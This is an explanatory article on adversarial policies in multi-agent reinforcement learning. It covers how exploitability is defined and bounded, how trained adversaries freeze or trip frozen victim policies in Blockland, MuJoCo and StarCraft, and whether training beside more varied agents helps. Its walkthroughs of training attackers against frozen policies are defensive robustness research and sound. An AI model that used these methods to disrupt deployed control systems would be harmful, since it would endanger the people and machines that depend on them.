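# Training control policies on more varied data about other agents: what it does for robustness and why wide coverage gives no guarantee

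## What does it mean for another agent to exploit a control policy?

A control policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. Engineers now often train these rules instead of writing them by hand, and many trained policies have to work among other agents, as a self-driving car does among pedestrians and other drivers. During training, the policy encounters only what those other agents happen to do. If one of them later does something else, the policy may do badly, even after millions of training steps and even if the task is unchanged. An agent exploits the policy when it causes this kind of failure. One remedy is to train the policy beside agents that behave in more varied ways, so that fewer situations are new to it. To judge whether this works, we need an exact definition of exploitation and a way to test for it.

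Lim and Soh (2022) give a small simulated example in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot on one side of a road has two boxes to load onto a cart. A person walks about on the other side, and neither the robot nor the person may cross. The robot observes the person's position as well as its own and those of the boxes and the cart, but the person cannot physically get in its way.

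### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The designer uses the reward to express the task, which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as stating the agent's goal and leaving open how it should behave. For example, Lim and Soh's robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, and loses 0.005 at every step, so a perfect run scores a little under 6.

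The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s, and training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. In practice, π is usually a neural network, and training changes its weights.

Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Lim and Soh set γ to 0.99, which gives a reward 100 steps away about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. In their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends after any given step, which is 1% for Lim and Soh's robot.

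Many experiments on exploitation use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for training, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The current policy acts for a while, and the algorithm then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. It also removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update (20% in Lim and Soh's runs), which makes one odd batch of experience less likely to ruin the policy.

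### Two agents, one of them frozen

The standard model for two agents is a two-player Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule, and a reward function for each agent. At every step the robot picks an action a and the person picks an action b. The transition rule P(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability that state s′ comes next, and each agent's reward may depend on both actions. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) also includes the discount factor and the distribution of starting states in the definition. Each state is a joint state that describes the robot, the person, the boxes and the cart together, so the state changes even if only the person moves.

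Most work on exploitation uses zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. The box task is not naturally zero-sum, so Lim and Soh made it so by setting the person's reward to the negative of the robot's. Much of the later work follows the framework of *Adversarial Policies* (2019), in which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues preferred zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving. For example, people can easily delay a car that brakes for anyone who steps into the road, but it should still brake for them.

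The victim is the policy under test, and its weights are frozen. The adversary is another agent, trained to make that particular victim do badly. The frozen victim cannot adapt to the adversary, but Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

Freezing also makes the attacker's problem much simpler. If the robot follows a fixed π, the chance that the person's action b leads from s to s′ is

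P_π(s′ | s, b) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

and the robot's action has dropped out of the left-hand side. Suppose that in some state the robot steps towards a box nine times in ten and stands still otherwise. For the person, those odds are now a fact about the environment, like the odds of slipping on ice. The same substitution works for the adversary's reward. What remains is an ordinary one-agent learning problem with the victim built into the dynamics, and PPO can go to work on it. The attacker does still have to learn: someone who knows the rules of the game perfectly but does not know π does not know P_π. And the reduction depends on the freeze. If the robot kept learning during the attack, P_π would shift as the adversary trained.

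The attacker's powers are deliberately limited. The person in the box task may walk in any pattern on the far side of the road but may not cross it. The attacker may practise against the robot's frozen policy until the training budget runs out, but may not alter the robot's observations or weights. Earlier attacks on neural networks typically altered the inputs by changing pixels in an image. Gleave and colleagues argue that most real attackers cannot do this. A pedestrian, for example, can change what a car's camera records by moving around, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

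Papers differ on how much the attacker may find out about the victim. Gleave and colleagues allow only black-box access, in which the attacker can observe the victim's actions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), the attacker can also run the victim's network on any input, but can't see its weights. It uses these queries to predict the victim's replies when it plans its own moves. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access and note that anyone who can run a copy of a commercial or open-source system has it. The term doesn't always mean the same level of access, since Czempin and Gleave use it for permission to train against a fixed victim without inspecting its weights.

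### Exploitability and why a trained adversary only bounds it

Write J(π, σ) for the return the victim can expect when it follows π and the other agent follows σ. The best response to π, in a zero-sum game, is the σ that makes J(π, σ) as small as possible. Exploitability is how much π loses against that opponent, relative to optimal play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

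exploitability(π) = V − min_σ J(π, σ), where V = max_π min_σ J(π, σ)

V is the value of the game: the most a player can guarantee itself, whatever the opponent does.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, V is 0, because a player who chooses at random with equal odds breaks even against everybody. A player who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper, so their exploitability is 1. A player who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each loses to that opponent half the time and wins a quarter of the time, so their exploitability is 1/4. In the box task, the person cannot obstruct anything, so an optimal robot would score the same whoever was walking across the road. Apart from what the robot would lose anyway by carrying boxes imperfectly, any loss the person can cause comes from how its policy reacts to seeing them.

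(Figures from different papers need some care. A common relative of exploitability, NashConv, adds up the losses of both players' policies, and *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, divides that sum by the number of players to get its exploitability figure.)

The formula does not distinguish an opponent that has found a particular weakness from one that is better at the game. Wang and colleagues wanted to show that their Go adversaries had found a weakness, so they looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. Their adversaries fit the pattern, since they lose to most amateurs.

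The trouble with exploitability is the minimum. Finding it exactly means searching the whole game for the best response. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for limit Texas hold'em, with roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, and hopeless for Go, with around 10¹⁷⁰. So researchers train an adversary, call it σ̂, and use it in place of the true best response. No opponent can push the victim below the minimum, and therefore

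V − J(π, σ̂) ≤ exploitability(π)

Suppose an optimal robot would score 5.5 and a trained walker holds the victim robot to 2. The victim's exploitability is then at least 3.5. It may be higher, because another way of walking might hold the victim to 0. If the trained walker finds no weakness, the victim may have none, or the training may have missed it.

The bound can be loose, even for simple policies. Timbers and colleagues tested their learned attacker on basic poker policies whose exact exploitability is known. Against a player that always calls, the best possible attacker wins an average of 2.33 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per game. Their attacker won 1.61, or 69% of that, while an older search method with built-in poker knowledge won 2.31. Against a player that acts at random, the learned attacker reached 99% of the maximum and the older method 65%. An attack method that is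 nearly perfect against one policy can therefore miss about a third of the possible winnings against another.

The usual response is to train several adversaries and keep the most damaging. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, train ten PPO attackers from each side of the game for 3,000 updates each, play 100,000 games with each attacker and keep the strongest. They call the result a "budgeted lower bound" and compare it only with results obtained at the same budget. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses three attackers that each learn in a different way. These approaches bring the lower bound closer to the policy's true exploitability, but a gap remains.

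Worst-case loss also doesn't measure how hard it is to find a winning attack. Timbers and colleagues illustrate this with chess. A strong program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. To measure the effort an attack takes, Czempin and Gleave count the training steps an adversary needs before it gets ahead of the victim, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, count the computation.

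### Why the other agent shapes the training data

Let the robot and the person act together for many episodes and record what share of the time they spend in each joint state. That record is the visitation distribution. For episodes of T steps it is

d(s) = (1/T) · Σ_t Pr(the state at step t is s)

Both policies determine d, because the transition rule depends on both agents' actions. If the person walks differently, d changes even if the robot's policy stays the same.

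The robot's undiscounted return over an episode equals T · Σ_s d(s) r(s), where r(s) is its average reward in state s. In the box task, r(s) depends only on the robot's behaviour in that state. Once the robot's policy is fixed, the person can lower the return only by shifting d towards joint states where that policy acts badly.

Whether such states exist depends on the visitation distribution in training, because PPO improves the policy using the states that come up. If the person in training rarely goes near the far corner of the map, joint states with the person in that corner make up a small fraction of the data. Mistakes in those states barely reduce training return, so the updates put little pressure on the policy to correct them. What the robot does there depends mostly on what the network learned from other states. An adversary can keep the robot in these states by standing in the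 corner for the whole episode.

Holeček and Lisý argue that when a learner cannot observe the other agent's actions, the model of the environment it builds is also specific to that opponent, because the learner cannot separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. They tested this in a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the payoff whenever either player plays paper. A model given both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, but a model given only its own player's action had a larger error after training than before.

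### Replayed, transferred and fresh attacks

Suppose a walker has learned to disrupt the robot, and the engineers respond by retraining the robot alongside a wider range of walkers. They could test the retrained robot against the old adversary, which was trained against the robot before retraining. They could run a transferred attack, using a walker trained against a different robot, perhaps one given the same training from a different random start. Or they could run a fresh attack by freezing the retrained robot and training a new adversary against it.

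In every case the engineers substitute some σ for the best response, so they get a lower bound on exploitability, and any successful attack proves a weakness. Failed attacks differ more in what they show. If a replayed walker no longer works, the robot can now handle that walker, which is unsurprising if the robot trained against it or something similar. A transferred walker never had the chance to adapt to this robot. Only a fresh attack searches for the retrained robot's own weaknesses, and if it fails, it shows only that a search with that budget found none.

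An adversary trained against a defended policy can win far more often than one trained before the defense. In 2019 Gleave and colleagues studied a simulated game in which one humanoid robot tries to run past another. Their adversary won 87% of games against the original runner, but around 10% after they trained the runner further against it. A new adversary trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the first had against the original. Tseng and colleagues found a similar pattern in Go in 2024. An old adversary won no games against a defended program, but 92% after it trained further against that program. The 92% counts as the result of a fresh attack, even though the adversary did not start from scratch, because it trained against the defended program.

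Transferred attacks are useful for testing whether an attacker needs any access to the victim. Wang and colleagues treat an attack on an unseen victim as the extreme case of black-box access. Transfer can also show that a direct attack was weak. Lim and Soh found that a walker trained against one robot sometimes hurt a second robot more than the adversaries trained against that second robot did, so those adversaries cannot have been best responses.

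Researchers do not always put their published defences through the hardest test, which is a new attack on the defended policy. Czempin and Gleave note that Guo and colleagues (2021) hardened a victim by training it against adversaries but never attacked the hardened victim, and that Vinitsky and colleagues (2020) tested their policies on adversaries from other training runs. Both experiments are reasonable, but neither includes a new attack.

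## Does a robot trained beside a wider-ranging walker become harder to disrupt?

Lim and Soh built the box task to test whether another agent could disrupt a robot merely by standing where the robot observes it, and found that it could. When they trained new robots beside a person who wandered more widely, the adversaries did almost no damage. The experiment is small, but it changes only how the person walks in the training data.

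The task runs in Blockland, a simple simulated world. At every step the robot and the person each choose one of six actions: move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever is nearby. An agent that interacts picks up a box, or puts down the one it is carrying if it is next to the cart. It can carry only one box at a time. An episode ends when both boxes are on the cart or after 500 steps. The robot earns 1 for a pick-up, 2 for a delivery and −0.005 per step, so over 500 steps a robot that stands still scores −2.5, and one that delivers a single box and then stops scores 0.5.

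The robot's observation is a list of twelve numbers: the coordinates of both agents, both boxes and the cart, and how many boxes each agent is holding. Lim and Soh gave the robot this short, exact description of the whole scene, which rules out faulty perception as an explanation for its failures. Faulty perception could have explained why earlier attacks on simulated humanoids worked, because those policies had much longer observations. The robot's network has two hidden layers of 64 units and no memory, so its choice at each step depends only on the current twelve numbers.

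### Attacks on robots trained beside a random walk

In the first half of the experiment, the person the robot trains beside picks one of six actions at random, with equal odds, at every step. Lim and Soh trained five robots this way for 800,000 steps each, changing only the random seed. They then froze the robots and trained three adversaries against each one, again for 800,000 steps. They scored every pairing over 30 episodes.

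Beside the random walk, all five robots came close to the maximum score in every episode. The adversaries cut the mean return by as much as 126%, from roughly 5.5 to about −1.4. A robot that delivers at least one box can't score below 0.5, so in this worst pairing the robot must have delivered nothing in more than six episodes out of ten. Lim and Soh write that "all three robots" lost heavily to at least one of their own adversaries, presumably meaning all five. They claim only "at least one", so some of the fifteen attacks may have failed.

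The robots mostly failed by freezing. In the episode that Lim and Soh illustrate, the person goes to a corner and loiters there, and the robot stops on its way to the second box and never moves again. They don't explain the freeze, but it may happen because the policy has no memory. If neither agent moves, the twelve numbers stay the same, and the policy gives the same odds for the next action as before. If those odds heavily favour an action that changes nothing, the robot is stuck until the person moves. A person on a random walk soon moves, but an adversary can keep the robot stuck by staying where it is.

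The attacks also worked on robots that the adversary had not trained against. One adversary, trained against the fourth robot, lowered the third robot's score by 6.05 points, which is more than that robot's entire normal score. It also hurt the second robot's score more than any adversary trained against the second robot did. The damage varied from robot to robot, and Lim and Soh take this as a sign that the five policies really differ. But all five had trained beside the same kind of walker. If that walker rarely visited the corners, none of the robots had much practice with a person standing there, and one adversary could exploit the same gap in several of them.

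### How far the two walkers stray

Lim and Soh suspected that the adversaries worked by showing the robot unfamiliar observations, and wondered whether training it with a person who explored more of the space would help. So they replaced the random walk with a "natural walk", in which the person picks a random direction, keeps to it for a random 5 to 15 steps, and then picks again.

Both walkers move randomly, and neither reacts to the robot. The natural walk is more predictable, since someone who is heading left will probably still be heading left a step later. Yet it produced more varied data. Heat maps of where each walker spent its time show that the natural walk covered clearly more of the accessible area.

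Lim and Soh give no distances, so we estimate them here from the walkers' rules, assuming an open grid without walls.

A robot that delivers both boxes in T steps scores 6 − 0.005T, so a typical score of 5.57 means the episode lasted 86 steps. How far does the person get from the starting point in that time?

On the random walk, the person moves on 4 actions out of 6, and each move is independent of the one before. Moves in different directions cancel on average, and the mean squared distance grows in proportion to the number of moves:

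random walk: mean squared distance = (4/6) · T

On the natural walk, the moves within a run all point the same way, so a run of L steps adds L² to the mean squared distance. If every whole number from 5 to 15 is equally likely, a run lasts 10 steps on average and the average of L² is 110. There are about T/10 runs in T steps, which gives

natural walk: mean squared distance ≈ (T/10) · 110 = 11T

Taking square roots gives distances from the start of about 8 step lengths for the random walk and 31 for the natural walk after 86 steps, and about 18 and 74 after the full 500. The natural walk gets about four times as far in any given time. The random walk's idle steps explain a small part of the difference, but the natural walker would still get 3.3 times as far if the random walker moved at every step.

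The random walk has a (1/6)¹⁰ chance, or about one in 60 million, of taking any given ten steps straight in one particular direction, such as towards a corner. The natural walk has about a one in seven chance of going ten steps straight in that direction for each run.

Researchers had already used the same technique to improve a learner's own exploration. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) studied a common method in which an agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows its current policy. In their open grid, the agent starts at the top centre and its policy goes straight down. With ε at 0.5 or less, the agent hardly ever left a narrow band around that path. Even when every action was random, it took a very long time to visit the bottom corners. When they had the agent repeat each random action for a random number of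 steps, it explored the grid much more efficiently. Lim and Soh in effect made the other agent, rather than the learner, repeat its random actions in this way.

The arithmetic also suggests that the random walk's data becomes narrower as the robot improves. A beginner fails to finish, so its episodes run to 500 steps, by which point the random walker has about a 6% chance of being 31 or more step lengths from the start. A skilled robot finishes in 86 steps, which cuts that chance to below one in a million. The robot therefore sees a distant person mostly early in training, before it has learned to load boxes, and gets almost no practice loading them with the person far away.

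### Results after training beside the natural walk

Lim and Soh trained five robots beside the natural walk and tested each against the random walk and fifteen adversaries, for a total of 80 pairings. The mean return was between 5.27 and 5.60 in every pairing, and only three of the 75 pairings with an adversary had a mean below 5.5. Against the random walk, which these robots had not trained with, the means ranged from 5.56 to 5.59, so wider experience did not reduce their ordinary performance.

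The three lowest means, 5.27, 5.38 and 5.43, may still include some freezes. If a robot that normally scores 5.57 froze in one episode out of 30, its mean would drop to about 5.40 if it had already delivered one box, or about 5.30 if it had delivered none. A few slow episodes could lower the mean by as much, so the averages don't show which happened. Either way, the improvement is very large, since the earlier robots' scores had fallen below zero.

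Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this, since all five of the new robots held up. It is still uncertain how hard the adversaries tested them and which property of the natural walk protected them.

### Old adversaries or new ones?

The adversaries in the results table have the same labels as in the earlier transfer experiment, and Lim and Soh don't state whether they retrained them. They may have reused the original fifteen, which had learned to disrupt robots trained beside the random walk, or repeated the whole procedure, with three new adversaries for each new robot.

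If the experiment reused the old adversaries, all 75 pairings test transferred attacks. The results then show that the new robots lack the weakness the old robots shared. The new robots may have other weaknesses that nobody has searched for.

If the researchers trained new adversaries, 15 of the 75 pairings are fresh attacks and the evidence is much better. Each of the original robots lost heavily to at least one of its three adversaries, whereas all fifteen new attempts, with the same budget, would have failed. That still would not prove the robots safe, because the original adversaries were not always the most damaging to their own targets.

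The means provide little evidence of whether the adversaries were new. The lowest, 5.27, comes from a robot facing an adversary with the robot's own label, as one might expect if the adversaries were new. But the other fourteen such pairings have means between 5.55 and 5.59, about the same as against the random walk. Lim and Soh released their environment and training code, so anyone could settle the question by training five robots and fifteen adversaries from scratch. At 800,000 steps each, that would take 16 million steps with very small networks.

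Whether the attackers are old or retrained can change the result a great deal. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attacked policies using bystanders, agents that take no part in the victim's task. In one test, a small battle in the video game StarCraft II, the victim had been hardened with PATROL, an existing defence based on adversarial training. It won 82% of games under attack, but only 38% after Peng and colleagues retrained the attackers. They also changed the number of attackers, so retraining may not account for the whole drop. If Lim and Soh used old adversaries, their table corresponds to the 82% figure and has no figure corresponding to the 38%.

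### Does the robot ignore the person?

Since the person cannot obstruct anything, a robot that ignored the person's position would be immune to every adversary in this task. The obvious way to achieve this is to set the network's weights on the person's two coordinates to zero, so that those inputs have no effect on the rest of the network.

Lim and Soh checked whether training had disconnected the input for the person's position by summing the absolute values of the weights attached to each input as training went on. The sums for the person's position did not go to zero for robots trained beside either the random walk or the natural walk. The robots trained beside the natural walk still held up against the adversaries, so their robustness doesn't come from a disconnected input.

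The weights might well stay. They start at random values, and the training settings that Lim and Soh list include no penalty for large ones, so nothing pushes a weight towards zero if it is harmless in training. For example, a unit in the first layer receives w·h + b plus contributions from the other inputs, where h is one of the person's coordinates, w is the weight on it and b is a learned constant. If h hardly changes during training, w·h is nearly constant and b can absorb it, so the robot performs well with almost any w. But if an adversary later moves 31 step lengths away, the unit's input shifts by 31w, and training never included a shift of that size.

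When the robot learns to load boxes beside the natural walk, h varies widely. If the action changes for the worse when h changes, the robot loses reward and training corrects it. Training can do this without making w zero, because later layers can cancel the effect. For example, two units might both respond to the person's position with a weight of 3, and the next layer might subtract one unit's output from the other's. The position then has no influence on the action, even though the first-layer weights add up to 6. Lim and Soh mention cancellation as a possibility but think it may be hard for a network to learn.

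They hypothesize that the robot saw such a wide range of observations in training that it learned the right response to them, but they left testing this to future work. The sums of the weights can't test it because they don't show whether cancellation happens. A better measurement would keep the robot, boxes and cart in place, move the person to every point on the far side of the road, and record how the odds of each action change. If wide coverage taught the robot to disregard the person, the odds should barely change for robots trained beside the natural walk. For the other robots, the odds should change most at points that the random walk seldom reached.

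### Breadth, or time spent at the edge?

The natural walk differs from the random walk in more than how much ground it covers. A walker that goes straight for up to 15 steps will often reach the edge of the map. If it keeps pushing against the edge for the rest of those steps, it will spend a lot of time there, which is also where the adversaries stayed. Training beside the natural walk may then have protected the robots by showing them the attack itself, with variety as such contributing little.

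Physicists have studied almost the same walk, because some bacteria swim in straight runs and change direction at random between them. Angelani (2022), in *Confined run-and-tumble swimmers in one dimension*, worked out the case of a swimmer between two walls. On reaching a wall it stays there, pushing, until it happens to turn around. In the long run, the share of time it spends at the two walls together is

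share at the walls = 1 / (1 + D/(2ℓ))

where D is the distance between the walls and ℓ is the average length of a run. The natural walk has an ℓ of 10 step lengths. If the walls were 40 step lengths apart (a distance picked for illustration), the walker would spend a third of its time pressed against one or the other. In Angelani's model the share falls to zero as the walker loses its persistence. On a grid, a random walker that stays put when a wall blocks it ends up spending equal time at every position, and the two end positions out of 41 get about 5%.

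The exact share depends on how much the run lengths vary. Elgeti and Gompper (2015), in *Run-and-Tumble Dynamics of Self-Propelled Particles in Confinement*, simulated swimmers that move in a plane between two parallel walls and can head in any direction. For the same spacing and average run, their formula gives about 20% of changes of direction at a wall if all runs are equally long, and about 26% if run lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short runs are common and a few are very long. The natural walk's runs of 5 to 15 steps vary less than exponentially distributed runs. All these shares are long-run averages, and an 86-step episode that starts in the middle of the map may end before the walker's share settles near them. They also apply only if Blockland's walker keeps pushing at the edge instead of turning away.

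The robot has no memory and does not observe speeds, so it can't distinguish a person loitering in a corner from one passing through. Its training depends on how often it has to act while the person is there. Time at the edge is therefore part of coverage in this task, and it may be the only part that mattered.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about other attacks. If the breadth of the walker's behavior protects the robot, training should also guard against weaknesses that nobody has found yet. If the protection comes from time spent at the edge, where the natural walk seldom goes, the training is like practice against one known adversary, and a new adversary might find another such spot. Such narrow practice can also worsen performance when there is no attack. When Peng and colleagues retrained a StarCraft victim against a fixed set of attackers, its win rate under attack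 rose from 0% to 80%, but its success rate without attackers fell from 95% to 35%. Lim and Soh's robots showed no such drop, although their task is much easier.

Two more walkers would help to separate the explanations. One would cover a wide range in long runs but turn back before reaching the edge. The other would go straight to the edge and stay there. If new adversaries defeated the robots trained beside one of these walkers but not those trained beside the other, we would know whether the natural walk's breadth or its time at the edge had mattered.

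### How far the result extends

Lim and Soh tested one level of one simulated world with one learning algorithm, PPO. They say they don't know whether the weakness comes from neural networks in general or from a quirk of PPO. In 2022 they were also running attacks in other standard test environments, and early results suggested that the attacks worked there too, but those results don't show whether the remedy does. The paper's web page adds no later findings, and Lim's *Publications* page lists newer work but no follow-up to this experiment.

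The task is also better suited to wide coverage than most. The robot's best action never depends on where the person is, so it only has to learn that the same response is right for every position. The person is confined to a flat strip of ground, so a walker can visit most of those positions. Lim and Soh doubt that anyone could cover the observation space so fully in a more complex setting.

A bystander can also be relevant. Peng and colleagues trained three adversarial cars to interfere with three others on a simulated highway, and the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%. A car on the same road can block a lane or force another driver to brake, so a policy that had learned to disregard other cars would crash into them. A driver needs many different responses and needs to know which one to use in each position.

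## Is unfamiliar behaviour enough to make a policy fail?

Training a policy alongside more varied agents should help if the policy fails mainly in states it has never seen. Lim and Soh suspected that their box-carrying robot failed for this reason. But their adversaries were both unfamiliar to the robot and trained to harm it, so we can't tell from its failures which of the two mattered. In 2019, Gleave and colleagues had tried to separate the two effects by comparing trained adversaries with untrained opponents that behaved almost as strangely.

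### A blocker that never stands up

They attacked policies that Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018 for simulated contests between two robots. In one of these contests, You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line behind the blocker, and otherwise the blocker wins. The runner observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of the blocker's joints.

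Bansal and colleagues had trained the policies by self-play, in which policies learn by playing against copies of themselves or each other. Each policy trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, which should have prepared it for unfamiliar behaviour. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and rewarded it only for winning.

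The adversary won 86% of games against the runner (87% elsewhere in the paper), while a normal blocker won 47%. Yet the adversary never stood up or touched the runner. It dropped to the ground and lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over.

Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to check that it was reacting to what it observed. They replaced the blocker's joint positions in the runner's input with fixed numbers from a typical starting pose and left the rest of the policy alone. If the adversary had been physically in the way, blinding the runner would not have helped. But the blinded runner won 99% of games against the same adversary, much better than it did when it could see, even though an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse with more information. Blinding did hurt the runner in ordinary play, where the normal blocker won 78% of games instead of 47%.

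### How unusual the runner's activations were

Gleave and colleagues then looked inside the victims' networks. A network's activations are the numbers that its internal units output for a given input. The researchers recorded 128 of them at every step, for 20,000 steps against each opponent, and fitted a Gaussian mixture to the activations from games against one normal opponent. A Gaussian mixture is a formula for how likely each combination of activations is:

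p(x) = Σ_k w_k · N(x; μ_k, Σ_k)

Here x is the list of 128 activations. Each of the 20 terms is a bell-shaped distribution with centre μ_k, spread Σ_k and weight w_k, and fitting places these distributions where activations were common. A low p(x) means that activations like x rarely or never came up in normal play.

The adversary produced the least likely activations of any opponent, followed closely by an opponent taking random actions. Normal opponents from other training runs mostly produced activations similar to those from the normal play that the researchers had held back as a check. In the humanoid sumo game, though, these opponents produced activations as unlikely as those from random behaviour.

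So the adversary's behaviour was unfamiliar to the runner's network, but random behaviour was almost as unfamiliar, which counts against the coverage explanation.

### Opponents that are strange but harmless

Gleave and colleagues tested the victims against an opponent that moved randomly and a limp one that exerted no force. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner beat each of them in more than 99% of games, compared with 53% against a normal blocker. The unfamiliar behaviour of these two opponents was not enough to make the runner fail.

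The two opponents also won less than 1% of sumo games, but this is weaker evidence. A sumo player loses by falling first, and a humanoid that goes limp falls on its own, so it may lose before the victim has had to deal with it.

In Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out, the random and limp goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games. Here unfamiliar behaviour may well have been enough to make the kicker fail. The rules complicate this result too. A goalkeeper that stays near the goal wins whenever the kicker misses, so some of those wins could have come from ordinary bad kicks.

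Gleave and colleagues concluded that most of the victims could handle unfamiliar observations that nobody had optimised against them. The best support comes from You Shall Not Pass, which involved only one runner. Random behaviour may also not have been very unfamiliar to that runner. The Gaussian mixture describes games against one finished opponent, not everything the runner met in training. Opponents early in self-play probably flailed too, so the runner may have had some practice against similar behaviour. Random pushes on a joint also tend to cancel out, like the steps of the random walker in the box task, so a random opponent may try only a narrow range of poses.

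### What the attacker's training adds

A random opponent's effect on the victim is an average over whatever unfamiliar states it happens to reach, whereas a trained adversary can seek out the state that harms the victim most. Suppose, for illustration, that one unfamiliar pose in 10,000 makes the runner fall. An opponent that passes through 100 random poses per game would reach that pose in about 1% of games. An adversary in training also needs luck to find the pose, but it can then adopt the pose in every game.

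How rarely a state came up in training therefore doesn't determine how badly the policy acts there, although the policy is more likely to act badly in a rare state. Some attackers choose states directly for the damage they can cause. The attack in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for critical states, where a poor action by the victim has an unusually large effect on the outcome. Such a state could be quite common in training.

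The attacker's options also depend on how much of the victim's input it controls. Gleave and colleagues compared two versions of the sumo game. A humanoid opponent contributes 24 joint-position numbers to the victim's observation, and a four-legged "ant" contributes 15. If each number could take ten values, the humanoid would have 10²⁴ possible poses and the ant 10¹⁵, a billion times fewer. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of either set, but the humanoid gives an attacker far more poses to search.

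The adversaries were indeed much less successful as ants. As humanoids, they learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle its opponent. Two other victims lost to their adversaries in 62% and 45% of games, less often than they lost to the best normal opponents.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the two bodies differ in more than their number of joints. An ant has four legs, so it may stay upright even when its policy chooses very bad actions. An attacker also doesn't need to change many inputs, since the person in the box task could freeze the robot by changing little more than two coordinates.

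### Practice against one adversary

Retraining the runner against an opponent that writhed on the ground protected it against that adversary but not against new ones, which suggests that unfamiliar behaviour wasn't the only reason it had failed. A runner retrained only against the adversary also forgot how to play against a normal blocker. When Gleave and colleagues retrained another runner against a random mixture of the two, it kept more of its old skill, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from 48% in that comparison.

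The new adversaries beat both retrained runners by lying flat on the ground and tripping them, whereas the first adversary had never needed to touch the runner. Gleave and colleagues found this hopeful, because the retrained runners seemed harder to confuse and the attacker had to interfere physically instead. They suggested continually adding new opponents to a training population. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it had already been vulnerable to tripping before the retraining.

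### When the random agent is a team-mate

Peng and colleagues, whose 2025 attacks used bystanders, report in passing that one randomly acting agent can severely raise the failure rate. That agent was on the victims' own team, not a bystander or an opponent, so this finding need not contradict the result from You Shall Not Pass.

The StarCraft victims in Peng and colleagues' experiments were used to random bystanders because they had trained alongside them. In four different battles, the victims won 95% to 100% of games without an attack, but only 0% to 10% after Peng and colleagues trained the bystanders to cause failures. The drop can't be attributed to optimisation alone, because the trained behaviour was new to the victims as well as harmful, and random movement produces only a narrow range of behaviour. The experiments also don't include a victim blinded to the bystanders, which would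 help distinguish confusion from obstruction.

The task gets easier when an opponent acts at random, because it stops opposing the team, and harder when a team-mate does, because it stops helping. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured both effects in a simulator modelled on StarCraft battles by replacing a share of either the opponents' or the team's actions with random ones. The figures below are for teams trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, playing against opponent strategies used in training.

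| Share of actions replaced | Team's win rate with random opponents | Team's win rate with random team members |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 54% |
| 10% | 28% | 52% |
| 20% | 64% | 40% |
| 40% | 96% | 29% |

When 40% of the opponents' actions were random, the team almost always won. The dip in its win rate at 10% is odd. Opponents that act randomly one time in ten are still capable, so unfamiliar behaviour alone might have caused the dip. But the win rate didn't dip in the same way against strategies that were new to the team, and it's unclear whether the teams had also trained with the random actions.

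A random team-mate does harm partly because the team loses that member's help and partly because the other members may fail to adjust. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also uses StarCraft battles, lets us estimate how much each matters. An ordinary team won 98.7% of games undisturbed and 78.6% when an attack replaced some members' actions at random. A team trained to withstand a more sophisticated attack won 99.4% undisturbed and 95.9% under the random one, because its members had learned to cover for each other. The replaced actions therefore need not lower the win rate by more than about 4 percentage points, and most of the ordinary team's 20-point loss came from failing to adjust.

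The more sophisticated attack cut the ordinary team's win rate to 39.4%. It disrupts one member and then the members that would react most strongly, at moments when a model predicts the greatest loss. The attack overrides its victims' actions, which the person in the box task could not do, but the comparison gives a rough estimate of the effect of optimisation. The win rate fell by 59 points, compared with 20 under random disturbance. The gap varied widely between battles. In one with eight soldiers on each side, the team won 69% under random disturbance and 11% under the optimised attack, while in another it won 91% and 84%.

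This sort of failure can happen even when no team-mate behaves strangely. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most teams' win rates fell sharply when the researchers disabled one or two units. Win rates fell less for teams that had trained with disrupted cooperation.

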